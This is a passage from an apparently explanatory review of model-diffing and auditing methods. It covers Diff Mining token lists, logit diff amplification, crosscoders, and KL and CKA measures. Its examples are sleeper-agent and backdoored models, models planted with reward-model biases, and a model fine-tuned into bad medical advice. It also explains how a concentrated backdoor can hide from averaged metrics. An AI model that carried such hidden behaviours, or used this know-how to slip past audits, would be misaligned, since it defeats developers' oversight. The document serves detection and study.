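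Tokens related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs appeared near the top of the list, including "chocolate", the programming language "Kotlin" and the names of several chemical elements. The token "AI" came first, which points to the theme that all the beliefs share. With multilingual text, words for colours rose to the top, matching the belief that reward models score Spanish answers higher when they mention a colour.

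An auditor who saw "chocolate" among the tokens would still have to work out what the model does with chocolate. The researchers also counted matches generously, by comparing the tokens to a list of beliefs they already had. That list covers recipes, mathematics, technology, poetry, several programming languages and much else, so words like "math" and "Tech" could match something by chance. Applying the same matching to a model trained on other data would show how many matches to expect from a model that lacks these beliefs.

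The list can also contain real changes unrelated to the purpose of fine-tuning. In many cases, adding ordinary web text to the training data moved pornographic words up the ranking. The researchers suggest that the extra training partly undid the suppression of such words from instruction training.

### Amplifying the difference

Logit differences can also be used to generate text. Aranguri and McGrath (2025) proposed *logit diff amplification*, which adds a multiple of the difference to the fine-tuned model's logits as it generates text. Suppose a model starts a harmful answer with probability 1 in 1,000, and its base model does so with probability 1 in 100,000. Adding the difference once more multiplies the odds by about 100, so the harmful answer begins about 9% of the time, or roughly once in 11 samples instead of once in 1,000.

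Developers already use this method on large models. *Diff Mining* cites a section on it in Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety report published with the model in September 2025. A large multiple makes the text incoherent, and a behaviour that is improbable enough may need a multiple that large to appear. Diff Mining avoids this problem because it never generates text from the amplified logits.

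### What each method needs and returns

| Method | Requires | Extra training | Returns | Main test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed dictionary | Aligned activation spaces, an SAE for the base model | None | Ranked features of the base model | Steering |
| Stage-wise diffing | Two versions of one model, the fine-tuning data | Four further rounds of SAE training | Features placed by two cosines | Two kinds of sleeper agent, a control, steering |
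| Difference autoencoder | Aligned activation spaces | One SAE | Features of the change | One planted backdoor |
| Transcoder adapter | Same architecture, suitable text | One transcoder per layer, trained through the whole model | Features of the added computation | Predictions, reasoning tests, removing features |
| Activation Difference Lens | Aligned activation spaces | None | Tokens and steered text | Graded agent, 33 models |
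| Diff Mining | Same tokenizer, access to logits | None | Ranked tokens or topics | Graded agent, 52 known biases |

Diff Mining has the loosest requirements. It could compare two models with different architectures, as long as they use the same tokens. It also works with log probabilities, which some companies provide for models whose weights are private. But many of these companies return log probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, and the method also needs them for much less likely ones.

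Its researchers recommend it as one of the first steps in an audit, which seems reasonable because it takes few resources. Three of them also worked on the Activation Difference Lens paper, and both papers use the same agent and grading method. The two sets of results are therefore easier to compare, but much of the graded evidence comes from one research group and one set of model organisms.

The simplest alternative is to have a language model read many pairs of answers from two models and write hypotheses about how their behaviour differs, without using activations or logits. Barez and colleagues describe such a method by Kempf and colleagues (2026), which matched an SAE-based method on many measures and described more abstract differences. It can't find a behaviour that never appears in the answers, so more resource-intensive methods need to find hidden or rare behaviours to justify their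 use. The sleeper agents and the 52 biases test this. Most of the 33 model organisms are easier tests, because their fine-tuning is detectable on almost any text.

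## How do these outputs relate to single-number measures of fine-tuning?

A ranked list of features or tokens can suggest what fine-tuning changed, but it doesn't show how much the model changed overall. Developers who have to choose between dozens of training runs usually want that as a single number. Five kinds are common:

- The change in score or loss is the difference between the two models' accuracy on a benchmark, or between their next-token losses on the same texts.
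- The weight distance is $\|\theta_{ft} - \theta_{base}\|$, where θ is the list of all the weights in a model.
- The size of the activation difference is the average of $\|h^{ft} - h^{base}\|$ over many tokens at one layer.
- Layer-by-layer CKA compares each layer of the base model with the same layer of the fine-tuned model, using the similarity score from 0 to 1 described earlier.
- The *KL divergence* measures how far apart the two models' next-token predictions are.

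If p and q are two probability distributions over the next token, the KL divergence is

$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\,\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

where v runs over every token in the vocabulary. If the text really came from p, this is how much higher q's average next-token loss would be than p's own. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

The divergence depends on which model is p. Suppose the base model gives "yes" and "no" a probability of 50% each, and the fine-tuned model gives them 90% and 10%. The divergence is 0.51 with the base model as p and 0.37 with the fine-tuned model as p. Researchers average the divergence over many contexts, so the result also depends on the prompts they choose.

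### How well the numbers track behaviour

Two fine-tuned models with the same score on a new task can differ greatly in which earlier skills they have lost. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, using either supervised fine-tuning, which imitates example answers, or reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own correct answers. They tried dozens of training settings and tested the resulting models on six older benchmarks, covering skills such as common sense, general knowledge and coding. Reinforcement learning left scores on these benchmarks nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them, most sharply for the models trained on mathematics.

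To find a number that predicts forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a much smaller model, a three-layer network, to recognise clothing and to tell even digits from odd ones. They then fine-tuned it on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing. The fine-tuned network's KL divergence from the original, measured only on the digits, predicted the forgetting with an R² of 0.96, meaning that a fitted curve accounted for 96% of the variation. Measures of weight change had R² values of only 0.34 to 0.58. In the language models, the R² for KL was 0.71.

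The researchers also tested the link with an intervention. Many labellings are correct in this task, because any even digit is an acceptable answer for an image of an even digit. They worked out which correct labelling would keep KL lowest and trained a network on it. This network forgot even less than one trained with reinforcement learning, which is better evidence for the link than a correlation alone.

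*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker relationship between KL and forgetting. Across its models, training methods and datasets, the correlation was 0.52, equivalent to an R² of 0.27 for a straight line. When it compared two kinds of supervised fine-tuning, a larger KL did not always go with more forgetting. Its result isn't directly comparable with that of *RL's Razor*, which fitted a curve, and it estimated KL from only 100 examples, which adds noise. Still, a correlation of 0.52 is too low to support calling the relationship a law, as *RL's Razor* does.

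Weight distance probably does worse because many weight changes don't affect the output, such as rotating a layer's activations and undoing the rotation in the next layer.

The size of an activation difference has a similar weakness, because the effect of a difference also depends on its direction. As described earlier, replacing the trace left by narrow fine-tuning raised the loss on the fine-tuning data. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* also reports a control with 64 other directions, each the difference between the base model's activations at two random tokens. The effect there was mostly close to zero. The researchers avoided purely random directions because later layers might ignore them, which would have made the test too easy.

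A larger difference isn't necessarily easier to interpret. Including the effects of chat training made the differences substantially larger but didn't improve the agents' grades.

### Using CKA to choose a layer

Layer-by-layer CKA can suggest where in a network to look. In *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026), Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues fine-tuned a half-billion-parameter Qwen model on bad medical advice. CKA between the original and fine-tuned models stayed high in the early layers, fell in the last three, and was lowest at the third-to-last. This pattern barely changed when they reworded the prompts or repeated the fine-tuning with other seeds.

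CKA can't show whether the third-to-last layer affects the fine-tuned model's advice. Patching can test this by replacing the layer's activations with the original model's while the fine-tuned model writes its answers. On 93 prompts that described medical emergencies, this raised the share of answers recommending urgent care by 11.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 20.4). Patching the third layer instead had no significant effect.

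This shows that the patched activations matter, but it is weak evidence that the change is where CKA was lowest. Only two fine-tuned layers process the activation after a patch at the third-to-last layer, compared with nearly all of them after a patch at the third layer, so we would expect a large recovery from the later patch regardless of where fine-tuning had acted. Patching every layer in turn would show whether the recovery jumps at the layer with the lowest CKA or rises steadily with depth.

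### Small KL, different insides

A low KL divergence doesn't guarantee that two models represent their inputs similarly. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) proves that two models can have an arbitrarily small KL divergence even though no linear map makes their representations match. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) shows that if the models satisfy a boundedness condition, a small KL divergence does limit how far apart their logits can be.

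KL can be small even when logits change a lot, because it gives very little weight to tokens that are unlikely under both models. In the earlier example from *Diff Mining*, the probability of "cake" rose from 1 in a million to 19 in a million. This adds only 0.00002 to 0.00004 to the KL divergence, depending on the order of the two models. A developer who looked only at KL would probably ignore such a small change, even though it pointed to the subject of the fine-tuning.

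### Two fine-tunes with the same average

Averaging can also hide a large change. Suppose an *even* fine-tune shifts the model's predictions by a KL of 0.01 on every prompt. A *concentrated* fine-tune leaves 99% of prompts untouched and shifts the other 1% by 1.0. The averages are

$$1 \times 0.01 = 0.01 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.99 \times 0 + 0.01 \times 1.0 = 0.01$$

If a base model answers a question "yes" half the time, a KL of 0.01 corresponds to a shift from 50% to 57%, and a KL of 1.0 to a shift from 50% to 96.5%. The fine-tune that spread its change evenly might have made the model slightly more agreeable, while the one that concentrated it might have installed a backdoor.

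A researcher can keep the KL for each prompt and read the prompts with the highest values. This takes no extra computation, and it would distinguish these two fine-tunes if the test set contained enough affected prompts. But a random sample of 100 prompts has a 37% chance of containing none, in which case the measured KL for the concentrated fine-tune is exactly zero. After finding affected prompts, the researcher still has to work out what they have in common and what inside the model responds to them.

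Real fine-tuning also changes predictions more at some tokens than at others. Minder and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B on the chat model's own answers. The average KL divergence between the two models over the first nine tokens they measured was more than three times the average over whole answers. The base model can largely continue an answer once it has begun in the style of a helpful assistant.

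### Dividing the KL among features

A crosscoder can divide this difference in another way, by feature. Minder and colleagues ran the chat model on 512 conversations, but replaced its activations at the middle layer with the base model's. This produced a certain KL divergence from the unaltered chat model. They then added a set S of crosscoder features to the base activations and measured how much of the divergence disappeared:

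$$h_S = h^{base} + \sum_{j \in S} f_j\,\big(d_j^{chat} - d_j^{base}\big)$$

The paper's formula adds only $d_j^{chat}$. For a chat-only feature, this is nearly the same as adding the difference, but the paper's expression for swapping in every feature at once requires the difference.

Adding all the features removed 59% of the KL over whole answers and 78% over the first nine tokens measured. The older L1-penalty crosscoder and the newer BatchTopK one gave almost identical results.

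To find which features were responsible, the researchers took the 3,176 features in the BatchTopK crosscoder with the highest relative decoder norms, which looked most specific to the chat model, and split them in half by that norm. On the first nine tokens, the more chat-specific half removed 50% of the KL and the other half removed 6%. So about 1,600 features, in a dictionary of nearly 74,000, account for much of the difference at the start of an answer.

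The same ranking failed in the L1 crosscoder, where the half with the higher norms did no better than the other half, and sometimes worse. Ranking the features by Latent Scaling, the test for false chat-only features, almost closed the gap with BatchTopK on the first nine tokens. This strongly supports the test, because Latent Scaling uses only activations, while the patching experiment measures predictions.

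A second run on 700,000 tokens of conversations with other chatbots gave similar results. Gemma hadn't written those answers, so the pattern doesn't depend on testing the model on its own text.

### What the dictionary leaves out

Differences between the models can also end up in the crosscoder's reconstruction errors. To measure how much those errors matter, Minder and colleagues made the opposite swap, keeping the crosscoder's reconstruction of the base model and adding the chat model's reconstruction error.

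Over whole answers, the error removed slightly more of the KL than all the features combined. On the first nine tokens, it performed more than twice as badly as the features. The dictionary therefore captures how the chat model opens an answer much better than how it continues one. Over a whole answer, reading only the features misses at least as much of the chat model's behaviour as it reveals.

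The two swaps together make up the full difference between the models' activations, yet the shares of the KL they remove add up to about 120%. This is possible because KL isn't proportional to the distance between activations. If it grew with the square of the distance, moving halfway from the base activation to the chat activation would leave a quarter of the KL, removing 75%. The other half of the move would also remove 75% on its own.

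By the same calculation, if KL grows with the square of the distance, the 59% reduction in the main result corresponds to moving only 36% of the way to the chat model's activations. The assumption is crude, but the calculation shows why "59% of the KL" shouldn't be read as "59% of what chat training changed". These percentages are more useful for comparing sets of features of the same size, such as the halves that removed 50% and 6%.

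### Dividing the KL by position

Many of the chat-only features activate mainly on the template tokens that mark turns in a conversation. To check whether these positions matter, Minder and colleagues used the chat model's real activations on template tokens and the base model's everywhere else. This left a KL of 0.239 over whole answers and 0.507 over the first nine tokens measured.

All these measurements exclude the first token of each answer. The model predicts that token from the last template token, so swapping in the real activation there would automatically have made its KL almost zero.

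The result was as good as, or slightly better than, adding the more chat-specific half of the features. Those features had halved the KL on the first nine tokens, so the KL there must have started at around 1.

This swap doesn't require training a crosscoder, so a researcher could use it to find out *where* in a conversation the two models differ, and have an answer in a few hours. They would still need the crosscoder's features to find out what the chat model represents at those positions, for example that the user has asked for something harmful.

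### Turning features back into numbers

Papers often summarise structured outputs with a number of their own. The most common is a count of exclusive features, and the two Gemma crosscoders show how little it can mean:

| | L1 crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chat-only features, by relative norm | 3,176 | 134 |
| Features that pass a strict Latent Scaling test, among the 3,176 with the highest norms | 13 | 301 |
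| KL removed by all features, whole answers | 59% | 59% |

The L1 crosscoder has about 24 times as many chat-specific features as the BatchTopK crosscoder when features are counted by relative norm, but only about 1/23 as many under the strict test, which requires both of a feature's ratios to be below 0.2. Both crosscoders describe the same two models and capture the same share of the KL, so neither count measures how much chat training changed the model. A count also gives a feature that controls refusals the same weight as one that fires on a rare punctuation mark.

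*Explained variance* is the share of the variation in the activations that a dictionary rebuilds. Researchers report it as a sign of quality, but a dictionary can score well and still miss the change they are looking for. These are the figures from *Delta-Crosscoder* for the Llama model with false beliefs about baking:

| Crosscoder | Explained variance | Found the change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delta-Crosscoder | 72.65% | yes |
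| With designated shared features | 72.65% | no |
| BatchTopK, 200 active features | 69.53% | no |
| BatchTopK, 400 active features | 77.73% | no |

The crosscoder with the highest explained variance missed the change, and two with equal scores gave opposite results. (All the explained variances in the paper are multiples of 1/256, apparently because of a low-precision number format, so scores reported as equal could differ by up to about 0.4 percentage points.) We should expect such results, because explained variance mostly measures how well a dictionary covers what the two models share. In the earlier example, leaving out a rare new direction raised the average error by only 0.001.

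The 1-to-5 grades a language model gives an agent's guesses come closer to what an auditor cares about, but very different guesses can get the same grade. For models with emergent misalignment, the rubric in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* assigns a 2 for identifying either the topic or the fact that the advice is bad. An agent that reports "this model was trained on medicine" therefore gets the same grade as one that reports "this model gives bad advice", although only the second report would worry a developer.

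Grades also mean different things for different kinds of model. For false beliefs, a 2 requires the right topic, and higher grades require specific claims from the training documents. For the guessing game, a 2 requires only something roughly related to the secret word. The researchers included the type of model in their statistical analysis of the grades but left its effect out of the main figure, because that effect mostly reflects these differences in grading. An average over all 33 models, or the share that reach a 2, combines grades given by different standards.

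Summary grades are still useful, because without them there would be no fair way to show that one method helps an agent more than another. But a reader who wants to know what a method found in a particular model needs the features, tokens and guesses themselves.

### Does comparing two models explain the change?

Ciaperoni and colleagues argue that even a good comparison doesn't explain why a model's behaviour changed. In their view, CKA can show where two models diverge without showing that the divergence matters. A crosscoder can list changed features that affect behaviour, but it can't show that this particular fine-tuning caused the changes, since any further training might have done the same. Patching can identify a mechanism, but an auditor may not be able to understand the result. They also see this as a legal problem, because they read the EU AI Act and similar laws as requiring companies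 to document what caused a serious incident.

They propose ten requirements for an explanation of a change in behaviour. The most demanding are these:

- It should identify differences that go with the change in behaviour, and set aside those that appear even when behaviour stays the same.
- It should survive rewording the prompts and retraining with another seed.
- It should be specific to the fine-tuning, which researchers can check with a *placebo* model that had similar but harmless training.
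- It should make predictions that an intervention, such as patching, could prove wrong.

For the medical model, the placebo was a copy fine-tuned in the same way on correct advice. The original model recommended urgent care on 29% of the emergency prompts. Training on bad advice lowered this share, and the confidence interval for the drop was 8.6 to 29.0 percentage points. The placebo showed no significant change, so the drop was caused by the bad advice rather than by fine-tuning on medical text in general.

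The paper's own feature analysis doesn't meet this standard. An SAE trained on activations from both models showed that fine-tuning had weakened features for confusion and for acute injuries, which fits the change in behaviour. But fine-tuning had also strengthened a feature for poisoning, overdose and other emergencies, and it isn't clear how that would explain why the model now recommends urgent care less often. By the paper's own labelling, neither the feature analysis nor the CKA analysis meets the requirement of being specific to the fine-tuning. The natural next step would be to compare both with the placebo.

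Model diffing researchers could reply that they already do much of this. Minder and colleagues patched features into a running model, and *Delta-Crosscoder* steered with every feature it reported. Bricken and colleagues' sleeper-agent study used a model that had never learned the hidden behaviour as a control, which served the same purpose as a placebo. The control also showed how unspecific their method was, which supports Ciaperoni and colleagues' point that such controls should be standard. Most crosscoder papers have no such control.

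A second reply, which is harder to answer, is that the proposed framework starts from a behaviour researchers have already specified and measured in both models, while model diffing is mainly for cases where nobody knows which behaviour to measure. If a developer already knows that a model has stopped recommending urgent care, the most worrying part of the search is over, and explaining the change is a separate task with stricter standards. A list of features can be a good source of hypotheses even if it doesn't meet those standards.

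### Choosing a measure

Developers who want to know whether fine-tuning damaged an ability should test that ability directly. When there are too many abilities to test, KL on the new task is an easily computed warning sign that they can track during training without data from older tasks. Weight distance is hard to recommend for either purpose. Layer-by-layer CKA is a reasonable way to choose a layer for patching or for training a dictionary, as long as the patching also covers other layers.

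An average KL doesn't show what fine-tuning changed, so the easiest first step is to look at KL separately for each prompt and token position. Features and token lists become worthwhile when the prompts with high KL have no obvious theme, or when the change is too faint to affect KL at all, as with "cake". After finding candidate features, researchers can remove them and measure, as a single number, how much of the KL or the behaviour disappears. That number means little without the same measurement for the reconstruction error and for an equally large set of other features.
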